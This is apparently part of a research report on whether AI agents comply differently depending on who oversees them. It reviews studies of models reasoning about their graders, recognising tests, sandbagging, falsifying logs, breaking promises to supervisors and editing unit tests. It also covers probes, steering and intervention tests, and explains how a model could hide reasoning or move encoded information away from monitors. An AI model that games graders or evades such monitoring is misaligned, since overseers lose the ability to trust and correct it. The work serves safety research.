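However, an agent can also avoid the penalty by disobeying everyone. Suppose 90% of overseers are lenient. Shirking with everyone then earns 1.125 points on average, and complying with everyone earns 1. Without a penalty, the agent would comply after strict-looking messages, since half of those would come from strict overseers. With a λ of 0.1, its best policy is to shirk with everyone, so the penalty makes it less obedient to strict overseers.

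A trainer can avoid this by choosing the response that the model should repeat. One method is to record how the model responds to an order with no cue, before it has learned to shirk, and then train it to respond that way whatever the cue. This works only if the model originally complied.

The trainer also has to know which cues to vary, much as using Other-Play requires specifying which relabelings leave a game unchanged. Names and writing styles are easy to swap. But when Williams and colleagues gave all users the same opening message, the prompt contained no cue to swap, and the model told users apart by how they reacted to its replies. To vary that cue, the trainer would have to pair whole conversations in which overseers behave differently and then give the same order.

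The right size for the penalty also depends on how well the agent can identify its overseer. In the example with equal numbers of strict and lenient overseers, a λ of 0.1 is enough to make the agent comply with everyone when the cue is 90% accurate. If the agent learns to recognize lenient overseers with certainty, it gains 0.125 points by shirking only with them, and the same penalty is too small.

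## Observations from frontier training: models that reason about their graders

AI developers already train each model under many graders, including automated tests and AI judges with their own criteria. No developer is known to have chosen this variety to make a model more open to correction. Models trained this way often reason about graders that nobody has mentioned to them, and sometimes appear to adjust their work to suit those graders.

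### Metagaming in OpenAI's o3

In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, use the term for AI models' reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. A coding model is metagaming if it considers whether hidden tests will run on its submission when the task doesn't mention any. Such reasoning can be wrong. For example, a model might correctly infer that it is in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it behaves as its developers intend, but wrongly conclude that the evaluation rewards following every instruction.

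Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. They studied o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, at different points in a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, before it had any safety training. An automated monitor flagged metagaming in the model's written reasoning during alignment evaluations and hard engineering tasks.

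During this stage, the share of alignment evaluations in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on the engineering tasks, which were not alignment evaluations. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both the evaluations and the engineering tasks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya have also seen it rise in more recent training runs.

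In a scenario called Log Falsification, where the model could falsify records to avoid a penalty, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase wasn't just a result of the model writing more. Training seems to have made the model think about tests more often, but the model didn't become significantly better at telling tests from real use when the researchers asked it directly.

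The model's behavior changed less consistently than its reasoning. It began searching its working environment for a grader it assumed was there. In another scenario, it answered a private survey about upgrades it might receive, then had to give a copy to a safety board that could deny them. As training went on, the model considered more ways someone might check or reward its answers, but its rate of misaligned actions started high and ended at about the same level.

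### When the incentive was present

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. In one scenario, the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, they said that scoring below the threshold would block deployment. Stated awareness of the evaluation rose over training in the first version but not in the second. This held for many definitions of awareness.

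Both versions told the model that it was in an evaluation, so that can't explain the difference. The first version gave the model a reason to consider what the evaluators wanted and whether they would notice deliberate mistakes, while in the second it could simply answer as well as possible. Similarly, the cooks trained by Mon-Williams and colleagues held more information in memory about a partner's speed when they could use it to assign jobs.

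However, a rule that punishes good answers is odd, and the oddness alone might make a model think harder about the test. The comparison also changed the consequences of a high score but kept the same evaluator. It therefore suggests that incentives affect how much a model thinks about oversight, but not that the model distinguishes between kinds of overseer.

### The wrong name for the tester

Models can be wrong about who is testing them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was in an evaluation but attributed the evaluation to another organization, such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are not sure that this is a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In the five alignment scenarios they examined most closely, "Redwood" appeared more often in the model's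 reasoning than "OpenAI".

Conditional compliance depends more on the overseer's type than on its name. A model that mistakes METR for Redwood Research may still have correctly inferred that somebody is looking for deception, and it could adjust its behavior accordingly. Asking a model to name its overseer is therefore a poor test of whether it has identified the overseer's type.

Loose vocabulary also makes metagaming harder to find. During training, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for oversight outside the scenario. Schoen and Nitishinskaya noticed this only after reading a lot of the model's reasoning themselves, and a search for "grader" or "test" would have missed these words.

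### After safety training

OpenAI trained o3 further before releasing it, including on alignment. The table compares the model late in its capabilities training with the version OpenAI deployed.

| Scenario | Metagaming before | Metagaming at deployment | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task (may claim to have finished a task that can't be done) | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
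| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Sandbagging, with high scores blocking deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Two very different changes could have caused the fall in Log Falsification, so it may not be the success it appears to be. The model may have learned to keep honest records for their own sake, so it no longer needs to think about who might check them. Or it may still notice that the scenario looks like a test and behave accordingly, but no longer write this down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are working on a way to tell which change occurred.

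A model could plausibly leave this reasoning out, because it may not need written steps to recognize a familiar kind of test, as it might for a complicated plan. The two possible models would differ only when nothing suggested that anyone was checking, because only the second would then have a reason to falsify the log.

Alignment training can fail to remove metagaming because metagaming also helps a model do well in that training. If the model guesses wrongly about what is rewarded, training may correct the guess more easily than it instills the motives developers intended. Penalizing metagaming in the written reasoning is risky because the model might learn to hide it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya therefore use what models still write about graders to check whether other detection methods work.

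Metagaming was rare in real use. After manual review, the researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations inside OpenAI with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies to the public. The two figures can't be compared because they come from different models, and both exclude any metagaming the models didn't write down.

### Grader awareness in Claude models

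In May 2026, Anthropic reported similar reasoning in its model Claude Opus 4.8. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and risks published at release, describes a tendency to reason about how its outputs would be graded. Anthropic judged that the tendency had only modest effects on behavior but was worth watching. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model leaves out. It adds that most of the AI evaluators belonged to the same model family, so they may have agreed because they shared assumptions.

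Anthropic looked more closely for unstated reasoning in its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. The researchers examined coding tasks from training with a tool that translates a network's internal activity into short descriptions. They distinguished "nominal" grader awareness, in which the model just registers that a grader exists, from "exploitative" awareness, in which it considers how the grader will interpret its actions.

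Most of the awareness was nominal, and almost none of it appeared in what the model wrote. A monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes. Exploitative awareness occurred almost only in tasks where Anthropic had judged the risk of the model exploiting an AI grader to be high. In those tasks, both kinds became more common during training, though nominal awareness rose more.

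In one case, a coding agent found the official solution to its task in the project's version history, which it had not been forbidden to search. It copied a detail from the solution, justified the choice as ordinary engineering, and didn't mention the source in its final report. The tool's description of the model's internal state when it did this referred to reasoning that had to look like "good engineering practice". Anthropic warns that the tool can invent things, so its descriptions are not reliable transcripts of the model's thoughts. The researchers also did most of this work on a version of the model that differed from the released one in important ways.

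The researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being graded during high-risk coding tasks to find out whether grader awareness affected its work. The model then less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or declared that it was following the user's instructions. Its reward for behavior on these tasks also fell. The content of its code seemed to change much less, although the researchers didn't measure this.

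This most resembles tailored service, with the model adapting to a grader it presumes is there. It is a little worrying, though, that believing in a grader made the model more likely to say it was following instructions. The experiment didn't measure whether it also followed them more closely. A coding agent with the same habit might assure every reviewer that it had undone an edit, whether or not it had.

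The model showed little grader awareness in real coding sessions inside Anthropic. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly. Other features of the training prompts must therefore also have encouraged the habits.

The newer Claude Mythos 5.1 often reasoned explicitly about graders during training. For Anthropic's *System Card* on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), another Claude model read training transcripts and flagged reasoning about a grader, unless the prompt had mentioned one. It flagged most of the long agentic coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate then stayed roughly constant. Claude Opus 5 had a similar rate on matched tasks from 16 coding environments chosen for high grader awareness. In environments that trained alignment, helpfulness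 and harmlessness, the rate for Mythos 5.1 was about 5% at the end of training.

A high rate at the start suggests that this stage of training didn't create the tendency. The model may have learned it earlier, for instance from text about how developers train AI. The steady rate doesn't contradict the rise in the June results, because those mainly concerned awareness that the model didn't state.

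### Ordinary inference or gaming?

Much of this reasoning about graders has an innocent explanation. Language models learn by predicting text, and to predict a text well they have to work out where it came from and what it is for. A tidy coding problem with precise requirements looks like an exercise, so a model is right to expect that someone will grade its answer. A job applicant given a coding puzzle makes the same assumption, which may help them interpret vague instructions. On this view, grader awareness is ordinary inference and not a sign of gaming.

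Most of the grader awareness in Mythos 5 was nominal, and Anthropic doesn't think Mythos 5.1 was gaming its grader in most of the flagged episodes. In a large group of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Models are also getting better at recognizing artificial settings. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Opus 4.8 could tell real deployment data from synthetic versions 79% of the time, up from 68% for Opus 4.7.

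Schoen and Nitishinskaya agree that metagaming does no harm in itself, but they worry about it because a model needs this kind of reasoning to get around monitoring or to fake good behavior in training. In the sandbagging scenario, o3's stated awareness rose only in the version where the model might gain something by thinking about the evaluators. If o3 had been reading the text neutrally, only to work out where its prompts came from, its stated awareness should have risen in both versions.

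This reply has limits, since people also think harder about an examiner when more depends on the result. The important question is how the model uses its inference. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 saw that a pharmacy system was about to dispense ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner, with no pharmacist on duty. It called the situation "a classic agentic safety test", considered what the "correct" behavior for the evaluation would be, and decided to alert someone without stepping in itself. A model could make the same decision out of concern for the patient. Telling the two motives apart would require an intervention test on the model's beliefs about its grader, like those Højmark and colleagues ran on other tasks.

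### Nobody controlled the grader

These observations can't show that training with a variety of graders causes models to think about their graders. Metagaming rose during o3's training, but the additional training could have caused the rise regardless of how varied the graders were. Only a comparison with a copy trained on the same tasks under a single grader could separate the effect of grader variety from that of more training.

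Most of the measurements also concern whether a model thinks it is being graded, which is a cruder distinction than whether the reviewer is strict or lenient. A model could think about graders constantly and still treat them all alike. None of these results shows whether a model accepts correction more readily from some types of overseer than from others.

A developer also couldn't learn this just by sorting existing records by grader, because different graders usually judge different tasks. Suppose half of the coding agent's tasks are long and half are short. Strict reviewers handle 80% of the long tasks and 20% of the short ones, and lenient reviewers handle the rest. The agent ignores who the reviewer is, but it obeys 95% of corrections on long tasks and 75% on short ones. If every task involves one correction, the agent will obey strict reviewers 91% of the time and lenient reviewers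 only 79%.

The agent would look conditionally compliant even though it had never identified a reviewer. With a different mix of tasks, the records could also hide a real difference in how the agent treats different types of reviewer. The company could avoid both errors by assigning reviewers at random within each kind of task and recording each reviewer's type.

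## Reading activations: does the model encode which overseer it has?

Behavior alone can't show whether an agent ignores its reviewer or identifies the reviewer without using that information. A probe might reveal the difference, much as probes recovered a cube's size from the robot hand's memory. No published study appears to have trained a probe for overseer type in a language model, but several have used probes to detect features of the user or whether the model is being tested.

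### Building a probe for leniency

To test whether its coding agent encodes a reviewer's leniency, the company could first write pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same bug, code and order to undo the edit, word for word, but the reviewer's earlier comments are lenient in one and strict in the other.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces an activation, a list of several thousand numbers. The company has to choose which layer and token to take the activation from. The last token before the agent responds to the order is a good choice because the order is worded the same in both conversations, so any difference between the two activations must come from the earlier comments.

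The simplest probe is the average difference between the activations. If *h(x)* is the activation for conversation *x*, and there are *n* pairs, the probe is

v = (1/n) Σ_i [ h(lenient_i) − h(strict_i) ]

Subtracting within each pair cancels much of what the two conversations share, such as the task. The probe's score for a new conversation is *v · h(x)*, computed by multiplying *v* and *h(x)* number by number and adding up the results. A higher score means the activation looks more like those from lenient conversations.

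Another option is logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number in the activation:

p(lenient | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h(x) + b)))

Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. This method often separates the training examples better, but with thousands of weights it can also fit accidental differences between those examples.

Researchers usually measure a probe's success by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen lenient conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen strict one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two lenient conversations score 3 and 1, and two strict ones score 2 and 0, the lenient conversation scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

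The company should calculate the AUROC on held-out overseers. If the same strict reviewer appears in both the training and test conversations, the probe could succeed just by recognizing that person. Held-out reviewers should also show leniency in new ways. If the lenient reviewers used in training all write short, cheerful messages, the test should include one who writes long, formal messages but never asks for test results.

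Both conversations in a pair should be on the same side of the split. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) followed this rule when probing a model that interprets images of construction sites, so that the probe couldn't succeed by recognizing a scene from its training. The company should also use a separate set of conversations to choose the layer, since the best of 80 layers will look good partly by luck.

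### Ruling out other explanations

An easy check is to shuffle the labels at random within pairs and retrain the probe, many times over. The average AUROC should be about 0.5. If it is higher, the procedure itself inflates the score, for instance because the company used the test data to choose the layer.

Simply shuffling the labels is sometimes too weak a control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed activations from models' step-by-step reasoning. The outcome of interest was more common at earlier steps, so a probe could do well just by detecting the step. The study therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same step. All 50 of its main probes still beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another. If strict reviewers handle most of the long coding tasks, the company should likewise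 shuffle labels only among tasks of similar length.

A probe can also learn a task by itself, without revealing much about the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorizing it. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. For identifying parts of speech, the results were:

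| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The more complex probe was no better at the real task but could memorize almost any labels, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about the network.

For overseers, a control task would give each reviewer a permanent random label and test the probe on new conversations with the same reviewers. A probe that does well is recognizing individuals. It could not have memorized labels for held-out reviewers. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike real language tasks because the best strategy for them is memorization. Low selectivity is therefore better treated as a warning than as an exact correction.

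A large untrained network can preserve information by accident, as Mikulik and colleagues suspected in their slot-machine tasks. To find out what randomized training added, the company should also probe the agent from before that training and a copy trained for equally long under a single reviewer.

Finally, the text itself may give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is how well simple features of the input predict the label, and a ceiling, which is the best possible prediction from the whole input. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

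U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If word counts alone predict leniency with a score of 0.85 and the ceiling is 0.95, a probe that scores 0.87 closes only a fifth of the gap. This would be weak evidence that the agent has formed a deeper idea of the reviewer. But it wouldn't be reassuring, because an agent can shirk in response to cheerful wording alone.

### Probes for who the user is

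*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) looked for an internal model of the user in LLaMa2Chat-13B, a small and now old model. It trained linear probes for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on synthetic conversations, using 2,400 to 4,500 for each attribute.

The probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98, but Garg's later analysis found that predictions from the text alone scored between 0.92 and 0.98. The activations contained information about the user, but the probes didn't show that the model had worked out much beyond what the wording revealed.

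A probe for leniency could easily have the same problem. If the company uses a language model to write the lenient reviewers' messages, they may be full of phrases like "looks great to me", which a word count could find. A harder test would use reviewers who write alike but ask about test results at different rates, as in the earlier example with several rounds of comments.

### Probes for whether the model is being tested

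Researchers have done much more work on probes that distinguish tests from deployment (real use) than on probes that distinguish strict reviewers from lenient ones. The first distinction is cruder, but the methods are the same and have many of the same pitfalls.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, probed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One set of training examples paired the question of whether the model was aware of being in an evaluation with the answer "yes" or "no". The probe was the average difference between activations at the two answers. The researchers built one probe for each of six sets of training examples at each of 80 layers, 480 in total.

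The best probe from the yes-or-no examples had an AUROC of 0.816 on a separate dataset of test and deployment prompts. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and a count of special characters 0.598. The researchers chose the layer by its score on this same dataset, so 0.816 is probably a little too high, but the gap between the probe and these baselines is too large for this to explain all of it. The probe also classified all the prompts in a set of insider-trading scenarios as tests, and 94% of those in a sandbagging set. In a third set, which had shorter and more realistic prompts, it classified only 37% as tests.

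*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same method to 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. It reports that the signal grows with model size as a power law, which would let developers forecast it in larger models.

There are reasons to doubt this forecast. The study measured how far each AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that consistently mistook tests for deployment counted as a success. It excluded Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, and the largest Gemma model was an outlier. For one model, changing only the template that formats conversations substantially changed the score. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) probed 35 models, and the highest AUROC, 0.86, came from a model with only 1 billion parameters.

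Format is an even bigger problem. Test questions often have numbered options and a rigid layout, while real users write more loosely. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from purpose by rewriting real users' prompts as benchmark questions and using dialogue excerpts as conversational tests. A standard probe trained only on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary user prompts, matched for length. A paired probe trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of each kind that the probes classified as tests:

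| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational tests | 0% | 100% |
| Real users' prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Real users' prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to recognize the layout of a benchmark. Rewriting user prompts in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

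The paired probe did much better, but it may have learned another shortcut. All the conversational tests came from one collection of dialogues, and the probe was trained and tested on prompts from the same four sources, so it could have learned to recognize that collection rather than tests in general. To guard against both shortcuts, a company whose strict reviewers tend to write numbered lists should include strict reviewers who chat and lenient ones who write lists in the probe's training data, then test the probe on reviewers from a new source.

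### The closest match to an overseer label

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, came closest to probing for an overseer. They used 16 pairs of prompts that matched in task, style and length but differed in whether the model was told it was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator.

The researchers then tested the probe on questions from an honesty benchmark and prompts from real users. In each of six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the probe reached an AUROC above 0.7 on at least one layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5. But the benchmark questions and user prompts also differed in topic, style and length. Matching the training pairs makes it less likely that the probe learned these differences, but the comparison with random directions doesn't rule that out.

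For one model, averaging the probe's score over all the tokens in a prompt gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle layers. The probe separated the two kinds of prompt but in the wrong direction, although the direction had been right on other benchmarks. A leniency probe could also reverse on a new group of reviewers, so the company would need to check the direction of its scores as well as whether they separate the reviewers.

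Heidari and colleagues also compared training stages of two Olmo models, whose developer publishes intermediate versions. The probe already separated tests from deployment in the base models, before any training to follow instructions. Its accuracy rose after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and changed little after that. A company that probed only the finished agent might therefore credit randomized training with something the agent had learned much earlier.

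The probe hardly predicted whether a model would mention being tested. Across all models and layers, the correlation between the probe's score and a judge's rating of the model's text was below 0.19, about the same as for random directions. What an agent writes about its reviewer would therefore be a poor check on a probe of its activations.

### A model trained to mark suspected tests

All these studies label each prompt by its source or framing. But a model can mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request, or a user's strange request for a test. To check a probe properly, researchers need to know whether the model took each prompt to be a test or a real request.

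In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to provide this label. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on fictional documents about AI models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training discouraged the model from discussing evaluations or the sign in its reasoning. When told it was one of these fictional models, it added the sign to 15% of its answers to real users' prompts. The rate rose to 62% when the researchers also said it was being evaluated, and fell to 0.2% when they said it wasn't.

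They then tested ten linear probes built on the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. It scored 0.794 on real users' prompts and 0.850 on a reasoning benchmark, but was no better than chance on the other two. Even the 0.850 is doubtful, because whether a prompt in that benchmark began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

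The probe built from Heidari and colleagues' 16 pairs had a median score of 0.485, no better than guessing. Two newer methods had limited success. One translates activations into likely words and reached 0.717. The other, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, reached 0.632.

The sign is an imperfect label. The model mostly used it when a question looked like a test question, and used it much less on safety tests, where the original model often remarked on the purpose of the request. Some of the probes' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the label. The extra training may also have changed the activations enough to make probes from the original model less accurate.

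A company could run the same check for overseers. It could train a copy of its coding agent to add a marker whenever the copy classifies a reviewer as lenient, then test whether the company's leniency probe predicts the marker.

### From encoding to use

As in the robot experiments, a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. When Nayan and colleagues reworded questions that asked models whether they were being tested, one model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. A probe trained on the original wording still separated the reworded questions almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98, so the activations contained information that the model's answers didn't reflect.

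Steering can test whether a model uses the information a probe reads, by adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model runs. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probe restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a sentence suggesting that the model was deployed restored 83%. The model could therefore respond to information about its situation, but changing the part of its activations that the probe read had little effect.

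Steering can also fail because it is too weak. When Nayan and colleagues steered a single layer, models' ability to distinguish tests from deployment changed by at most 0.017 in AUROC. But when they steered three layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its behavior changed on three tasks, and steering along random directions did not have this effect. On one task, the share of harmful requests that succeeded changed by 7.5 percentage points.

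Steering toward "evaluation" unexpectedly made the model less safe, even though telling models that a grader would assess them had made them comply with fewer harmful requests (13% compared with 18% on average). So the direction doesn't seem to correspond simply to a belief about being graded. A company that steered its agent toward "strict reviewer" might similarly change something other than the agent's belief about the reviewer.

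A direction can also influence a behavior without predicting when it will occur. On real users' prompts, the probe from the 16 pairs couldn't predict when Donnelly and colleagues' model would add its sign (the AUC was 0.477). Yet steering along the probe's direction in several layers raised the sign's frequency from 15% to 37.5%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 0.9%. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, steering with a probe that barely predicted talk of being tested could also increase such talk.

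Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across their models, including probe scores, answers to direct questions and changes in behavior. Only one of the 15 correlations between pairs of measures was statistically significant, and it didn't involve the probes. How accurately a probe identifies agents' overseers would therefore be a poor basis for ranking the agents by conditional compliance, and intervention tests are needed instead.

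### Interpreting a probe of the coding agent

If a leniency probe works on held-out reviewers and passes the controls, the agent isn't simply discarding information about who the reviewer is. It might use that information to tailor its explanations or to comply with some reviewers more than others, or it might not use it at all. A company that wants plain-language explanations for unskilled reviewers should expect a probe for skill to succeed, so a positive result is a reason to test whether the agent obeys all reviewers equally, not a reason to reject it.

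A null result is harder to interpret. The company may have probed the wrong layer or token, or the agent may encode leniency in a way that a linear probe can't detect. The agent might also react to particular phrases without forming a general estimate of leniency, much as the controller in Fujinami and colleagues' example adapted without storing a guess about its system. A null result would be more informative if the same probe detected leniency in a copy of the agent that the company had trained to shirk under lenient reviewers.

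If the probe becomes more accurate during randomized training, that fits the prediction that varied overseers teach an agent to identify them. But other changes could also raise its accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning strengthened the test signal in the Olmo models, although nobody had set out to vary their overseers. The agent may also learn to ask questions that draw out a reviewer's habits, so its later conversations would contain more evidence of who the reviewer is.

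A probe's score can fall because the data changed, even if the network has not become worse at extracting information. In an example from Garg, the data for a statistical task became less informative, and a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The best possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered about 80% of the available gap in both cases.

The company can avoid this problem by probing every version of the agent on the same fixed set of conversations. It should also decide whether to keep the original probe or train a new one for each version. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fitted probes to an unmodified model and applied them unchanged to versions with further training. If such a probe becomes less accurate, the information may have disappeared or moved to a different direction, and training a new probe can help distinguish the two. If new probes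 become more accurate under randomized reviewers but not in the copy trained with a single reviewer, the variety of reviewers is the most likely cause.

### Why training against the probe spoils it

A company that finds a strong leniency signal may be tempted to penalize the agent for it during training. The agent could then avoid the penalty either by no longer encoding leniency or by encoding it where the probe doesn't detect it.

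In a toy example, an activation has two numbers. The agent stores the reviewer's leniency in the first, which the probe reads and later layers use to determine whether the agent undoes the edit. If shirking under lenient reviewers still earns extra reward, training can move this information to the second number and adjust the later layers to read it there. The probe's AUROC then falls to 0.5, but the agent shirks as often as before.

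Real activations have thousands of numbers, which leaves plenty of room for this. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study that found more than 800 mutually perpendicular directions that each made a model write code. They cite another in which models produced the same harmful outputs through different activation patterns that safety probes missed.

Training against written reasoning carries a similar risk. On a benchmark of general knowledge, Donnelly and colleagues' original model wrote in 34.5% of cases that it recognized a test question. After training discouraged such statements, the model made them in 17% of cases but still put its sign on nearly every answer. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the model recognized fewer tests after the training.

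The penalty might also remove the information, as intended, but the penalized probe would give the same result if the information had only moved. A new probe might find the moved information if it was still in a form that probe could read. Penalizing each new probe would only encourage the agent to hide the information better. Even choosing the training run with the lowest probe score creates some of the same pressure, because it favors agents whose encoding the probe misses. It is safer to leave the probe out of training altogether and use audits to remove the extra reward for shirking.

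## Intervention tests: does behavior depend on the inferred overseer?

An intervention test can show whether an agent acts on what it believes about its overseer, which a probe can't. The most thorough such tests changed what models believed their grader rewards. They didn't vary the type of overseer, but much of their design would work in tests that do.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

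In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs through synthetic document finetuning. A language model wrote thousands of memos, news articles and textbook pages about an imagined world, and the researchers trained the tested model to predict that text. The documents described what graders or people preferred but never how AI models behave, so the tested model had no example to imitate.

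The researchers began with matters of coding style that have no right answer. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a comprehension, which fits on one line, or with a for-loop, which takes several. For each test, they trained two copies of a model. One copy learned that the grader rewards comprehensions and that users prefer loops, while the other learned the reverse. Both copies then solved the same programming problems. Højmark and colleagues define the grader gap as

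grader gap = R(grader: comprehensions, users: loops) − R(grader: loops, users: comprehensions)

where *R* is the share of solutions that use comprehensions. If the two shares are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and a model that sided with users would have a negative one.

A share already close to 100% has little room to rise, so the researchers usually compare log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share. On this scale, a rise from 95% to 99% is about ten times as large as a rise from 50% to 54%.

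If a model learns only that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing more of them, it may want to please the grader, or it may assume that users like comprehensions too and want to please the users. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early trials. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation that favored comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply, so it wrote comprehensions. The change in style was about the same whichever authority the documents described, so these trials couldn't show whom a model was trying to please. Giving two authorities opposing preferences removes the ambiguity, because the model can't please both.

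### The grader gap during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) of o3 from the capabilities training in which Schoen and Nitishinskaya had seen metagaming rise. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. The four authorities were the grader, users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. Each copy read about 9,200 documents and then worked through 14 sets of coding tasks.

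Averaged over the 14 sets, the grader gap grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest against all three opponents. The gaps between other authorities changed much less, so the model hadn't just become more likely to follow any authority it had read about. The growth was clear on short Python problems, but on tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that the gap between grader and users had grown.

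The late checkpoint also mentioned the documents more often in its written reasoning, so better recall could have widened the gap. When the researchers kept only solutions where the model correctly recalled someone's preference, the average gap still grew. But on ten of the task sets, this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's solutions. The model also almost never mentioned what users, the leadership or the EU wanted. In many cases it may have remembered the grader's preference and overlooked that anyone disagreed, which is different from knowingly putting the grader first. This difference matters less for correction, because nobody could rely on an agent to obey if it remembered only what the grader rewards.

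Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only with a certain tool, and it could get access to the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, in about 300 trials per copy:

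| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the higher rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also read that leadership wanted the task finished. In Log Falsification, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

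Of these results, this one comes closest to testing obedience, because the model kept or broke its word to a supervisor depending on what it thought the grader would reward. But the supervisor was the same in every trial, so the result doesn't show whether the model would keep its word to some supervisors more often than to others.

### Checking the method on models with known leanings

Nobody knows for certain whom o3 is trying to please, so Højmark and colleagues also tested models whose training gave clearer grounds for a prediction. Redwood Research had rewarded a copy of gpt-oss-120b for passing unit tests, and the copy had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On short Python problems, its grader gap for comprehensions, averaged over the three opponents, was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. The documents contained nothing about editing tests,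 so the training seems to have taught the model to follow graders in general, as well as to edit tests. Similar training raised the gap of another model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 points to 15, which fits Redwood Research's impression that Kimi K2.5 had absorbed the training less deeply.

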